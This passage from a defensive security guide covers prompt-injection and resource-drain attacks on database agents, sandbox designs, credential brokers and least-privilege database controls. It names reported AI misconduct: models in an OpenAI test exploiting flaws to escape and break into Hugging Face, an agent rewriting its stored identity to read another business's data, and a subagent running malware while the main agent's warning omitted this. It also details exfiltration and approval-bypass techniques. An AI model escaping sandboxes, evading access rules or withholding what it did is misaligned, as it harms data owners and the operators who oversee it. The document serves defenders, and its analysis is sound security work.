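Asking for matching results in SQL and Python sounds more harmless. If 37 of 1,000 products are defective, some SQL databases calculate 37/1000 as 0, because they discard the fraction when dividing whole numbers, while Python gives 0.037. An agent that doesn't recognise the cause may keep rerunning both calculations. But the open-source agents rarely got stuck this way, often because they skipped the second calculation or settled on one of the answers.

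The drain results for the commercial services are the least certain in the study. The researchers report drain success rates for both services but note that neither provides the execution records and token counts behind their measures, so it is hard to know what a fivefold increase means there. They also write that both services remain exposed to most drain attacks. Success rates of 24% to 80% support this for Databricks, but BigQuery's rates were only 0% to 16%.

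A fivefold increase in resource use is not always a sign of harm, since an honest analyst's thorough question can also cause one. It is more worrying that nothing in the open-source agents reliably stopped resource use from rising. At least 40% of DeepAnalyze's tests with resource-heavy queries used ten or more times the normal resources, as did at least 40% of its tests with low-value leads.

According to *Clawdrain* (2026), earlier drain attacks tried to make a model produce one very long reply. An agent gives attackers more scope because it can repeat small steps many times. In the attack described in *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026), a malicious MCP server changes only the visible text of its tools and replies. The agent still gives the user the right answer, but only after a long chain of unnecessary calls that raised the cost of a query by up to 658 times. Truthful text can also cause unnecessary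 calls. *OverServe* (2026) includes a tool that reports the progress of background updates, with a truthful note that the updates continue independently of the agent's calls. In two runs the agent made 42 calls, 8.4 times the normal number, and 38 of them only checked the status.

Restricting what an agent may do with untrusted data helps somewhat. In *A2M* (2026), such restrictions reduced the cost of a drain attack on one model from 32.4 to 9.0 times normal, but the attack would still count as successful under the fivefold test.

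### Newer models and independent evidence

Nobody seems to have independently replicated the study, and neither Databricks nor Google seems to have replied to it publicly. The researchers released their payloads, judging scripts and records of the open-source runs, so others could check those results. The commercial results are harder to check because Databricks and Google can change their services at any time. *AgenticDataBench* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) cites the study and shares an author with it, but it tests data agents on ordinary work, not on resisting attacks.

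The closest independent evidence comes from *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), which attacked database agents working under a coordinating agent. With GPT-4.1 mini, an attacker needed an expected four to nine queries per success, and larger databases were not consistently harder to attack. These results support the study's general claim that database agents are vulnerable, though the two studies used different attacks and counted results differently.

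All four models in the DB-GPT comparison now have successors, but newer models are not always safer. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) used an automated attacker that learns from experience, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the most vulnerable of nine models on one of its two benchmarks. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested "resource hijacking" attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max. The attacks succeeded in 58.0% to 96.0% of runs across three kinds of resource.

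Other tests give much lower figures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 leading models without the user noticing. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of the gap probably comes from what each test counts. A hidden takeover of an agent is harder to achieve than a wrong total or a slow query, so comparing the 88% for forged policies on BigQuery with the competition's 8.5% doesn't show that BigQuery is ten times as vulnerable.

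The study's assumptions also leave out attackers who supply the agent. The security company Tenable (2025) described a flaw in Google's Conversational Analytics that let an attacker create an agent with hidden instructions and attach a victim's data source to it. When the victim used the agent, it fetched the victim's data and sent it out in the address of an image. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) BigQuery Cross Tenant Data Sources Exfiltration* (2026) reports a similar, high-severity flaw in Gemini's shared workspaces in BigQuery, where an attacker's agent carried hidden instructions to ignore the user and query a table in the victim's project. None of the study's 14 techniques would have found either flaw, because they all give a malicious question or malicious data to a legitimate agent.

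## Sandboxing the code a model writes

A container like DB-GPT's is one kind of sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code inside it can reach. Sandbox designers assume that a model will sometimes write harmful code, so they try to limit what that code can do.

Suppose the shop wants a proper sandbox for its assistant's code interpreter. Charting this month's refunds takes one spreadsheet, a Python program and a few seconds of computing, so the sandbox should block almost everything else, including most system calls. A system call is a request a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system), for example to open a file or start a connection.

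| What the sandbox limits | What the code could do without the limit |
|---|---|
| Files | Read other employees' uploads or change the application's own program |
| Processes | Interfere with other programs or start new ones in the background |
| System calls | Use a rarely needed request to exploit a flaw in the kernel |
| Network | Send the spreadsheet to an outside server |
| Credentials | Log in to the shop's other services |
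| Computing time and memory | Slow the assistant down for everyone with an endless loop |
| Lifetime | Leave a file behind that changes what the next session does |

A gap in one of a sandbox's limits can undo another. Anthropic warns in its Claude Code documentation that code with unrestricted network access could send out the SSH keys it finds in files, and that code with unrestricted file access could tamper with the system to get network access. It advises developers to check the other limits whenever they relax one.

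### Ways to separate code from the host

Developers can sandbox this code in several ways, which differ mainly in how much software the code would have to get past to reach the host.

| Method | What separates the code from the host | What a single flaw could expose | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-process restriction | Checks inside the application, such as a list of forbidden Python modules | Everything the application can reach | Little lost speed, but many useful libraries stop working |
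| Operating-system rules | The kernel, which checks each file and connection against a policy | The user's account, or the whole machine if the flaw is in the kernel | Little lost speed, but some tools fail |
| Container | The kernel, which gives the code its own view of files, processes and networks | The host and its other containers | Little lost speed, but somebody has to build and update the container |
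| User-space kernel, such as gVisor | A substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the code's system calls | The substitute kernel's own process, which has few rights on the host | Slower file and network operations, and some incompatible programs |
| Micro-virtual machine, such as Firecracker | A separate kernel on simulated hardware, with help from the processor | Only the virtual machine if the flaw is in its kernel, but possibly the host if it is in the virtualisation software | More memory, a short start-up time and a suitable host |
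| WebAssembly | A runtime that confines the code to its own memory and the functions the host supplies | The process that contains the runtime | Programs need a special build, and many Python packages need adapting |

In-process restriction is the weakest of these because the harmful code runs in the same program as the checks and can get around them, as it could with Semantic Kernel's list of forbidden names.

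Operating-system rules and containers have much in common. On Linux, many coding agents use a small tool called bubblewrap, which relies on the same kernel features as Docker. A container normally starts with its own set of files, and a developer adds whatever the code needs. With bubblewrap, a developer often starts with the whole computer and removes access to parts of it, so it is easier to forget something. Both depend on a shared kernel, and a serious flaw in any of its hundreds of system calls could let code escape.

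gVisor, an open-source project from Google, reduces this risk by answering most system calls itself and passing only a limited set to the host. The extra step takes time. A program that mostly does arithmetic makes few system calls and loses little speed, while one that opens thousands of small files can become noticeably slower.

Firecracker, which Amazon developed, runs the code in a virtual machine with its own kernel. If the code takes over that kernel, it still has to break out of the virtual machine. Ordinary virtual machines offer a similar separation, but Firecracker leaves out most simulated devices, such as graphics cards, so it starts faster and contains less software to attack.

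WebAssembly started as a way to run fast programs in web browsers. A WebAssembly program can't make system calls unless the host supplies a function for them, so a developer can start with no access and add only what the program needs. WebAssembly works well for small calculations but less well for general data analysis, because Python's scientific packages contain compiled code that somebody has to rebuild for WebAssembly, and programs that start other programs usually don't work.

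Giving each session on the shop's server its own micro-virtual machine or gVisor sandbox seems worthwhile, because strangers can influence the code through support tickets and several employees share the server. Operating-system rules are often more practical on a developer's laptop, since a coding agent has to work on the real project with the tools already installed.

But the isolation method is only part of the design. In the three 2026 disclosures described below, the problems were in how companies had connected, replaced or bypassed a virtual machine, container or operating-system sandbox, and nobody had to break out of one.

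### Keeping the database password outside

Suppose the shop moves its interpreter into Firecracker and deletes each virtual machine after the session. A developer stores the database password in an environment variable and allows connections only to the database, so that the model's code can fetch data for charts.

A planted support ticket can now lead the model to write a program that reads the password and queries the database for every customer's details. The virtual machine works as intended, but the database returns the details because the login is valid. If the login belongs to the service account described earlier, the program can access all 185,060 rows. As in the Supabase demonstration, the details could leave through a reply on the attacker's ticket, using only the permitted connection. Deleting the virtual machine afterwards would not restore deleted orders or withdraw the reply.

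The shop could instead put a broker between the sandbox and the database. A broker is a small program outside the sandbox that holds the credential and passes on only approved requests.

1. The model's code asks the broker for the tickets since Monday. It uses a fixed request with a date in it and sends no SQL.
2. The broker checks that this kind of request is on its list and that the employee may make it.
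3. The broker puts the date into a parameterised query and runs it under its own login.
4. The broker returns the tickets to the sandbox, and the password stays outside.

An attacker who controls the code can still make any request on the list, so protection depends on which requests are listed and how they are limited. If the broker returns up to 1,000 tickets per request, a program could collect all 40,000 in 40 requests unless there is also a limit for the whole session. The tickets may also contain planted text, which the broker passes on like any other text.

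Some products already include a simpler kind of broker. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, lets users "mask" a credential so that commands in the sandbox see only a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox (a program that relays network traffic) replaces the placeholder with the real value in requests to allowed hosts. To do this, the proxy has to decrypt the requests, which requires a setting that is still experimental. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to mask, so users have to list each one themselves. If they don't specify which hosts may receive a credential, the proxy supplies it in requests to any allowed host.

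Snowflake, a cloud database company, uses the same idea in a cloud version of its coding agent. According to Snowflake's *CoCo CLI cloud sandbox*, the company fetches a user's GitHub token on its own servers and adds it only to requests going to GitHub, so the token never enters the container in readable form.

Both designs make a key much harder to steal, but they don't prevent its misuse. Code that can't read the GitHub token can still send GitHub any request the token permits. Snowflake says the cloud agent acts with the user's database rights, so a query that deletes a table will run if the user could have run it.

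In Claude Code, most database drivers, the components that programs use to connect to a database, ignore the proxy and fail even when the host is on the allowed list. Anthropic suggests running the script that needs the database outside the sandbox and having the user approve each run, but warns that Claude may be able to edit the script first. The shop would do better to put database access in a separate tool, such as an MCP server, which Claude Code runs outside the sandbox. However, the server provides no check on queries if it accepts any SQL.

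### Controlling connections and name lookups

Egress control limits the outside connections that sandboxed code can make. The strictest version blocks all network access, but then the code can't download packages or data. A common compromise is to block direct connections and send all traffic through a proxy that allows only listed hosts.

Claude Code's sandbox routes network traffic through a proxy, which checks the name of each requested host against a list of allowed hosts. On Linux, commands run in a separate network environment with no link to the user's network. On macOS, the operating system blocks most connections other than the one to the proxy.

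Such a list is only as safe as the sites on it. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out, since outsiders can receive data there too. The proxy normally relies on the host name that the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic to check it, so malicious code can sometimes name an allowed site and reach a different one. A company can instead use a proxy that decrypts and inspects the traffic, but this takes more work and adds another program that handles secrets.

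Name lookups are easier to overlook. Before a program can connect to a website, it has to look up the site's numerical address through the internet's Domain Name System (DNS). If the local lookup service doesn't have the address, it sends a query to a server responsible for that domain, which an attacker may control. The query can carry information to that server and the response can carry information back, so a firewall that blocks the connection but allows the lookup leaves a channel open.

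Amazon's AgentCore, a cloud service for running agents, has a code interpreter that uses Firecracker. Amazon had advertised the interpreter's Sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access", but the security company BeyondTrust found that it still allowed public DNS lookups. BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers sent commands to code in the sandbox and got files out using DNS lookups alone.

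The files came from S3, Amazon's storage service, which the interpreter could read with permissions the customer had assigned to it. These permissions could be far broader than a program that draws charts from one spreadsheet needs. The default role in Amazon's starter toolkit allowed reading all of the account's S3 storage, and gave full access to its DynamoDB databases and to every password and key in its secrets store.

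BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. Amazon released a fix on 1 November but soon withdrew it, and in December decided to change the documentation instead. It said publicly that the service was working as expected. Sandbox mode needed lookups to reach S3, and customers who wanted complete isolation could choose VPC mode, a private network in which they control the lookups. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and Amazon closed the channel in mid-April. At the time of publication, OECD's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter Vulnerability Enables Data Exfiltration via DNS* (2026) classed the flaw as a hazard rather than an incident because nobody had reported any harm.

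Amazon's reason explains why the sandbox needed some lookups, but not why it needed to be able to look up every name on the internet. A lookup service limited to approved names would also have let the code reach S3. Roughly speaking, Claude Code's proxy looks up a name only after checking it against the allowed list, and it blocks the type of traffic that ordinary lookups use from leaving the sandbox directly.

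The address that a name resolves to also needs checking, because an allowed name can point inside the company's own network or to the special address where cloud servers obtain their credentials. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused names that resolve only to local addresses such as the credentials address, but it still permits an allowed name that leads to a company's private network. Codex makes a similar check, but an attacker may be able to change the address between the check and the connection. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that the check only reduces this risk and recommends further network controls where hostile name servers are a concern.

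Every service the sandbox can reach is also part of its boundary. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a security test in July 2026 in which OpenAI's models were supposed to have no internet access. The models exploited unknown flaws in an internal package service and went on to break into Hugging Face's systems. Isolation therefore has to hold against capable agents that search for a way out, as well as against outside attackers.

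### When code runs without the intended sandbox

A sandbox protects only against code that runs inside it. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, had a code interpreter that normally ran Python in a Docker container. If it couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code in a weaker, in-process Python sandbox.

This fallback could let an attacker run programs on the host, according to *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), note VU#221883 from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. The weaker sandbox blocked a list of dangerous Python modules, but a gap in the list let code call functions outside Python's control. An application that a developer had tested with Docker and found safe could therefore become exposed if Docker later stopped working.

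CrewAI replied that it had documented the fallback, but accepted that users might expect Docker's protection throughout and that the switch to the fallback could happen silently. It first planned to extend the list, add clearer warnings and consider an option to refuse to run without Docker. By 20 May 2026 it had removed the whole interpreter, including the fallback, and it now directs developers to outside sandbox services. The notice also covered two flaws that let other CrewAI tools read private files or contact internal systems. CrewAI fixed these by checking file paths and web addresses.

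Removing the fallback is safer than repairing the list, since a longer list could still have gaps. Engineers call a system "fail-closed" if it won't run when its protection is missing. The command-line version of Devin, Cognition's coding agent, works this way. If a user or team has asked for the sandbox and it isn't available, the program won't start. In the same situation, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. An administrator can change this with one setting, which is essential for a company that relies on the sandbox.

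Snowflake's coding agent, Cortex Code, had a working sandbox. Some legitimate commands need network access or files that the sandbox blocks, so the model could request to run a command outside it. The user was supposed to approve each request.

PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes how the security company bypassed Cortex Code's request for user approval with instructions planted in a public code project. Cortex Code split each command into parts and asked the user only if a part looked unsafe, but it failed to check parts written in a certain way. The planted instructions led the model to write a malicious command in that form and ask to run it outside the sandbox. Cortex Code immediately ran the command on the user's computer without asking the user.

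The approval check also controlled whether a command could leave the sandbox, so one error defeated both protections. The attack worked in about half of PromptArmor's attempts. Outside the sandbox, the malicious program could use login tokens that Cortex Code had stored on the computer. PromptArmor used them to copy and then delete tables in a test database. In one run, a subordinate agent executed the command, and the main agent then warned the user not to run it but did not mention that it had already run.

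PromptArmor reported the flaw on 5 February 2026, three days after the product's release. Snowflake fixed it in version 1.0.25 on 28 February, and the program updates itself the next time a customer opens it. *CVE-2026-6442 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database (NVD), attributes the flaw to improper checking of commands. The model's ability to request to leave the sandbox made that error much more serious. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Code CLI sandbox*, the model can still make such requests by default, with the user's approval, but a setting forbids them.

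Claude Code has a similar option. If a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside, and the user's settings determine who, if anyone, approves the retry. In manual mode, the user sees a prompt. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the command, and in the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt. A rule that permits a command also permits it outside the sandbox, which may surprise a user who wrote the rule to avoid routine questions. Anthropic offers a strict mode that prevents these retries.

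### What leading coding agents do now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Snowflake all use the operating system's own controls when their agents run on a user's machine: Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The three companies' defaults differ considerably.

| Default on the user's machine | Claude Code | Codex | Cortex Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sandbox on? | No | Yes | No |
| Where can commands write? | Working directory and a temporary directory | Workspace, including temporary directories | Working directory |
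| Which sites can commands reach? | None until the user or a reviewing model approves | None | Any |
| Can the model ask to leave the sandbox? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The rows below the first describe behavior once the sandbox is on. Claude Code and Cortex Code both start with an empty list of allowed domains, but an empty list allows nothing without approval in Claude Code and allows everything in Cortex Code. A developer who switches between them and leaves the list empty could easily misjudge which domains are allowed.

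Limits on writing protect the agent's settings as well as the user's documents. A command that can change those settings could widen the agent's permissions in the next session, as in Forever Security's attack on Codex. Claude Code's sandbox therefore blocks changes to the files from which Claude Code loads its settings and tools, even inside the project directory. It also protects files that start programs automatically, such as those a terminal runs when it opens. Codex makes its settings folder and the version history inside a project read-only.

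Reading is less restricted. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can read almost the whole computer, including files with credentials, and Cortex Code allows reading everywhere. This helps programs find the libraries they need, but it means that the main protection for any key on the machine is control over outbound network traffic.

The sandbox may also cover less than a user expects. In Claude Code it applies to shell commands, the kind a user could type in a terminal. Claude's tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do MCP servers. A rule that stops a sandboxed command from reading a file therefore doesn't stop Claude's file-reading tool. To sandbox everything together, Anthropic advises running the whole program in a container or in a separate sandbox package that Anthropic publishes.

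Code running in a container can still steal credentials or take over the host. OpenAI provides an example container for Codex with a firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations. It warns that if a user turns off Codex's own sandbox inside the container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the user's Codex login. Giving sandboxed code access to Docker's control channel is worse, because code that can command Docker can effectively control the host.

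The cloud versions keep the code off the user's machine. In Codex's cloud service, the container can use the network and any secrets the user has configured during setup, for example to install private packages. The service then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user allows internet access. This is a simple alternative to a broker when the agent needs a credential only at the start, but it wouldn't help the shop's assistant, which has to query the database throughout the session.

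Snowflake's cloud agent runs each session in its own container and can reach Snowflake and a set of public package registries. Anyone can publish on several of these registries, so planted text could still lead the agent to install a malicious package, although the container would hold no files from the user's machine. An administrator can block all destinations outside Snowflake. If a user requests the local version's read-only database setting, the cloud version stops with an error because it doesn't support that setting, which is better than appearing to apply a limit it can't enforce.

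OpenAI says it requires its own staff to keep the Codex sandbox on. It allows connections to the destinations they normally need and asks for approval when Codex tries to reach an unfamiliar one. A reviewing model handles some of the approvals, which saves people from constant prompts. If the review itself fails, Codex doesn't carry out the action. Snowflake has a comparable reviewer, but *Security best practices for CoCo CLI* warns that it "isn't a security boundary" because its decisions are probabilistic. The same is true of any model that decides when code may leave a sandbox, so a company with sensitive data should set the limits in the operating system and the network, where planted text can't change them.

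## Restricting what the database account may do

Even a perfect sandbox does not block queries that the assistant's database login permits. The shop therefore also needs least privilege in the database, giving each component only the rights its task needs. The table lists the main ways to do this, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Control | Who enforces it | Can a misled model get around it? |
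|---|---|---|
| Separate database or copy without sensitive data | Whoever decides what goes into it | No, unless the agent also holds a key to the original |
| Role with narrow grants | The database | No, unless the role can change its own rights |
| View | The database | No, if the role can't read the tables behind it |
| Row-level security | The database | Only if a query can change the identity that the rules check, or the login is exempt |
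| Read-only login | The database | No, if the login has no right to write; possibly, if read-only is just a setting |
| Fixed parameterised queries | The application or MCP server | It can choose the query and its values, but can't rewrite the command |
| Checks on generated SQL | The application | Yes, if it writes a query that the check misjudges |

A separate database is the strongest control because no query can return data that isn't there. The assistant never needs the shop's 60 secret keys, so they can be moved elsewhere with little disruption. Supabase recommends connecting agents to development databases or anonymised copies. An analyst studying last year's refunds can work with a copy, but a customer asking about a parcel needs today's data. Support tickets are also hard to anonymise because people put names and addresses in the text. A copied ticket can still contain planted instructions.

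A role is a database identity with a set of rights, and a grant adds one right, such as reading a particular table. If a planted ticket leads the model to query the integration_tokens table under a role without the right to read it, the database returns an error. Administrator roles are a poor choice for agents because an agent using one can bypass row-level security, read stored login details and grant itself further rights.

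A view is a stored query that looks like a table. The shop could give analysts a view of its orders that shows the date, product and refund but not the customer. It could also mask part of a value, such as all but the last digits of a phone number. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of text-to-SQL systems, recommends masking along with read-only roles and access rules for each kind of user.

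### A customer's 12 rows

Suppose the shop opens its assistant to customers. After a customer signs in, the website starts a session under a role that can read only that customer's records and can't write anything.

| Table | All rows | Rows this session can read |
|---|---|---|
| tickets | 40,000 | 3 |
| customers | 25,000 | 1 |
| orders | 120,000 | 8 |
| integration_tokens | 60 | 0 |
| Total | 185,060 | 12 |

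12 ÷ 185,060 ≈ 0.0065%

An attacker who misled the model in a single session could expose or change every row under the service account described earlier. With this role, the attacker can expose at most 12 rows and change none, whatever query the model writes. The account takeover in Pedro and colleagues' job market example would fail because the role can't change an email address. The shop could also avoid model-written queries by putting the 12 rows into the context window at the start, as Pedro and colleagues suggest when the relevant data is small.

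The customer's own records remain exposed. If a courier can add a note to an order, for example, the note can carry instructions into the context window, because the role is allowed to read it. The assistant might then give the customer a false phone number for refunds, or put the customer's address into a link to the attacker's website. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the same danger in a database agent and proposes processing query results only with ordinary code, without showing them to the model. This doesn't work for an assistant that has to read and answer support tickets.

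The shop's own staff need far more data. If any support employee may have to help any customer, their role has to cover all the tickets, customers and orders, which is 185,000 of the 185,060 rows. Removing the keys is still worthwhile, but it barely changes the percentage of rows the role can read. It would be better to give the employee's session only the records of the customer whose ticket is open. The question about this week's complaints would then need a separate view with the text of the 800 recent tickets and no contact details. An analyst comparing years may need all 120,000 orders, so the shop can limit the analyst's access more by removing columns than by removing rows.

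### Tying each query to the signed-in person

Row-level security works only if the database can identify the person making the request. Suppose a tool for looking up orders takes a customer number as an argument. The model fills in the number, so planted text can influence which number it chooses. The application can check whether the signed-in person may see that customer, but a support employee will nearly always pass this check.

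In *The Stochastic Deputy*, Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in databases that several businesses share. They ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 trials, the agent had a plausible pretext for requesting another business's data, and it requested that data in 26 of them. The server checked each request correctly and still returned the data every time, because the user's login covered several businesses.

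The researchers recommend taking the business's identity from a signed login token, which the model can't forge, rather than from the tool's arguments. The agent then can't name another business when it calls the tool. However, in 12 of 56 trials, the agent changed the stored identity instead, because that set-up had left it writable.

An ordinary application can easily reproduce this weakness. The website logs in to the database under one shared role, stores the customer's number in a session variable and has the row-level security rules check that variable. If the model can write any SQL, it may be able to change the number. Microsoft's SQL Server lets the application lock such a value for the rest of the connection, but MySQL has no equivalent for its user variables, and any query can change PostgreSQL's ordinary custom settings. The shop could create a separate database login for each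 of its 25,000 customers, but fixed queries would probably be easier to manage.

Opening a database connection takes time, so applications usually keep a pool of open connections and reuse them. If the application doesn't reset the identity stored on a connection, the next customer to use it can see the previous customer's rows. Baig and colleagues avoided this by opening a new connection for each request, which took 638 milliseconds, about 21 times as long as a typical query. Part of that delay came from their network. They now think resetting the identity before each reuse would be a better design, but they haven't built it.

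The rules must also cover every table a query combines. In the hotel-booking database the researchers examined, a returning guest's booking at one hotel could point to a guest record created by another hotel. A query that correctly selected one hotel's bookings could therefore reveal contact details from another hotel's records. In the worst of the table relationships they checked, 15.72% of rows linked one business's data to another's.

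Baig and colleagues prefer to enforce all this with views, which were also faster in their tests. For a user with access to 20 businesses, the median query took about 1.5 seconds through the views and 10.1 seconds with a filter added by the application, largely because the database lacked a suitable index. But the production system still relies on the application's filter, since changing the database requires formal approval. Any code that bypasses that filter can read every business's data.

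### Why the database must enforce read-only mode

A database account without write permission can't delete the orders table, whatever SQL it sends. Many products offer a "read-only mode" that provides less protection. Anthropic's archived PostgreSQL MCP server put each query inside a read-only transaction. A transaction is a group of database commands, and in a read-only one PostgreSQL refuses changes until the transaction ends.

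Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains why the read-only restriction failed. The server accepted several commands in one request, so the first could end the read-only transaction and the rest could change data. PostgreSQL enforced the restriction correctly, but anyone who controlled the query could switch it off. The corrected version accepts only one command per request and discards the connection afterwards.

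Other MCP servers have had similar problems. OSV's *CVE-2025-59333*, an entry in a database of software flaws, describes one that checked whether a request began with `SELECT`, the SQL command for reading data, but a request could pass this check and still contain other commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-85787*, a September 2026 security bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, reports that the division's own MCP server for PostgreSQL had used an incomplete list of forbidden SQL.

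Five days later, AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) disclosed that the same server's read-only mode could let an attacker run operating-system commands on the database's computer. The attack worked only if the company managed its own PostgreSQL installation and had given the server a login with administrator rights or permission to start programs. Version 1.1.7 fixes both flaws, but a database role with narrow permissions, which AWS calls the strongest control, would have prevented the second even before the fix.

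AWS also recommends making a role's transactions read-only by default. This helps catch mistakes, but a PostgreSQL session can normally change that default, so the role should have no write permission. *SQL Query Engine* (2026) describes a tool that sets its database connection to read-only, and calls this a hard boundary. The setting is safer than an instruction in the prompt, but it leaves the login's existing rights in place, so that login should have no write permission either.

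### Fixed queries and checks on generated SQL

If the shop knows which questions its customers will ask, the model doesn't have to write SQL. A developer can write the queries in advance and offer each as a tool. For the status of an order, the query could be:

`SELECT status FROM orders WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?`

The model fills in the order number and the server fills in the customer number from the login. If an attacker guesses another customer's order number, the database finds no matching row. Without the condition on the customer number, the tool would have the same flaw as the order-tracking chatbot described earlier. A developer can forget that condition when adding a tool, so row-level security in the database is still useful.

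Pedro and colleagues recommend fixed queries rather than SQL written by the model. This is less flexible, since a customer can't ask anything the developer didn't anticipate. That may be acceptable for order tracking, but an analyst would soon need queries the developer hadn't written.

For applications that need free-form SQL, the researchers built LangShield, a set of extensions for LangChain. Two of them work on the query before it reaches the database. Query checking analyses the structure of the query and allows only `SELECT` commands. Query rewriting replaces a protected table with a smaller one that contains only the rows the user may see. Suppose user 5 persuades the model to request everybody's email address:

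`SELECT email FROM users`

LangShield changes this to:

`SELECT email FROM (SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5) AS users_alias`

The database runs the inner query first, so the outer query can return only user 5's address. The user ID comes from the website's login, so telling the model "I am user 2" has no effect.

| Attack on the job market | Query checking | Query rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Table deletion | Stopped | Not stopped |
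| Record change | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Table dump | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Write-rule bypass | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Read-rule bypass | Not stopped | Stopped |
| Answer manipulation | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Account takeover | Stopped | Not stopped |
| Average time per query | 0.7 ms | 1.87 ms |

Together they stopped six of the seven attacks and added less than three milliseconds of delay, too little to notice in a chat. The seventh, answer manipulation, still worked because it doesn't need a harmful query.

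The two methods handle these particular attacks, but the results don't show that the checker interprets every query correctly. In PostgreSQL, for example, a `SELECT` command can call a function that changes data. Rewriting also depends on a developer listing every sensitive table and the right condition for each. Database permissions avoid both problems. Pedro and colleagues left permissions out of LangShield because a developer has to set them in the database, outside LangChain, but they recommend using the two together.

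### Can the model apply the rules itself?

Some developers put the access rules in the prompt and expect the model to refuse forbidden questions. Klisura, Khoury and colleagues tested this in *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), using two sets of questions about databases. They defined four roles for each database, from one that could read everything to one that could read very little. The model received the question and the role's permissions and had to write a query or refuse.

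The researchers compared three designs. In the first, a single model decides whether to answer and writes the query. In the second, one model writes the query and another checks it against the rules. In the third, the researchers trained a small model on examples of permitted and forbidden questions. The table shows how often each design allowed a forbidden question on the harder set.

| Design | Short policies | Medium policies | Long policies |
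|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini decides and writes the query | 12.8% | 22.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini writes, then checks in a second step | 5.5% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| Mistral-7B, specially trained | 8.0% | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Short policies averaged about 2,700 characters and long ones about 22,700, a length real company policies can easily reach. The separate check was the safest design for short policies, but it let through a third of forbidden questions when the policies were long. Mistral-7B sometimes wrote "Access Denied" and then supplied the forbidden query.

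These percentages may be unreliable because they conflict with the paper's other scores. With long policies, for example, the paper also reports that the two-step design caught 97.4% of forbidden questions, so one of the two measures is probably mislabelled. The paper's combined refusal score, which also penalises refusing permitted questions, falls for all three designs as policies get longer.

The models in that study were small or are now old. Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, tested stronger ones on 53 databases from three collections. GPT-5 broke the rules in 2.6%, 10.5% and 17.8% of all cases, depending on the collection, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 4.9%, 7.7% and 13.3%. Both models now have successors, but even the lowest rate would be unacceptable if a shop relied only on the model to follow the rules, especially since nobody in these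 tests was trying to trick it.

Hiding the forbidden columns from the model did not reliably reduce violations. On one collection, it lowered the violation rate of a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 49.9% to 40.1% but raised GPT-5 mini's from 12.7% to 26.8%. In about 266 of GPT-5 mini's 410 violations with hidden columns, the model answered a question it should have refused but used only permitted data, so the answer would mislead the user without leaking private records. In the other 144, the model guessed the name of a real column it was not allowed to use.

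A model given the access rules is useful because it can explain a refusal or find a permitted way to answer, while the database can only reject the query. Fei and Yang don't propose replacing the database's own checks with such a model.

### Limits on time and rows

A role that can read only permitted data can still run an enormous query on it. For example, the drain attack that froze LAMBDA for 30 minutes needed only an inefficient join. A time limit makes the database cancel any query that runs longer than, say, 30 seconds. That would also cancel an honest analyst's yearly report if it takes two minutes, so the shop might give analysts a longer limit on a copy of the database, where a slow query can't delay customers' orders.

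A time limit also needs protection from the queries it controls. Datadog's researchers found that a query could change the limit for later users of the same connection, even when the database account had a narrow role. By setting the limit to one millisecond, an attacker could make almost all of those users' queries fail. Accepting one command at a time and discarding the connection afterwards keeps the change from reaching the next user. A separate program with its own login can also watch for slow queries and cancel them.

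Row limits restrict how much data a query returns. *SQL Query Engine* returns 50 rows by default and shows the model only three when it evaluates a query. Such limits save memory and slow bulk theft, although an agent could still collect all 40,000 tickets in 800 queries of 50 rows. They do little to stop queries that need heavy computation, because a query can compare trillions of pairs of rows and return a single total.

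Row limits can also produce wrong answers. If the employee asks for this week's most common complaint and the assistant receives only 50 of the 800 tickets, it may report the most common complaint among those 50 as if it were the week's. The tool should therefore include a notice in its results when it leaves rows out.

### Limits on combined answers

None of these controls stops an analyst from working out a private refund by subtracting one permitted total from another. Fei and Yang note that ordinary access rules don't cover this kind of inference. In their example, someone calculates a hidden salary from permitted columns for hourly pay and hours worked.

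A query budget limits how many queries one person may run. A budget of 50 a day would interrupt an agent that needs 301 queries to go through the shop's 300 cities. It would not protect one particular customer, since two queries are enough to learn about them. The service also has to count by person, because a new session would otherwise reset the budget. Even then, colleagues can combine their answers. An honest analyst exploring an unfamiliar problem might use up the day's budget in a morning.

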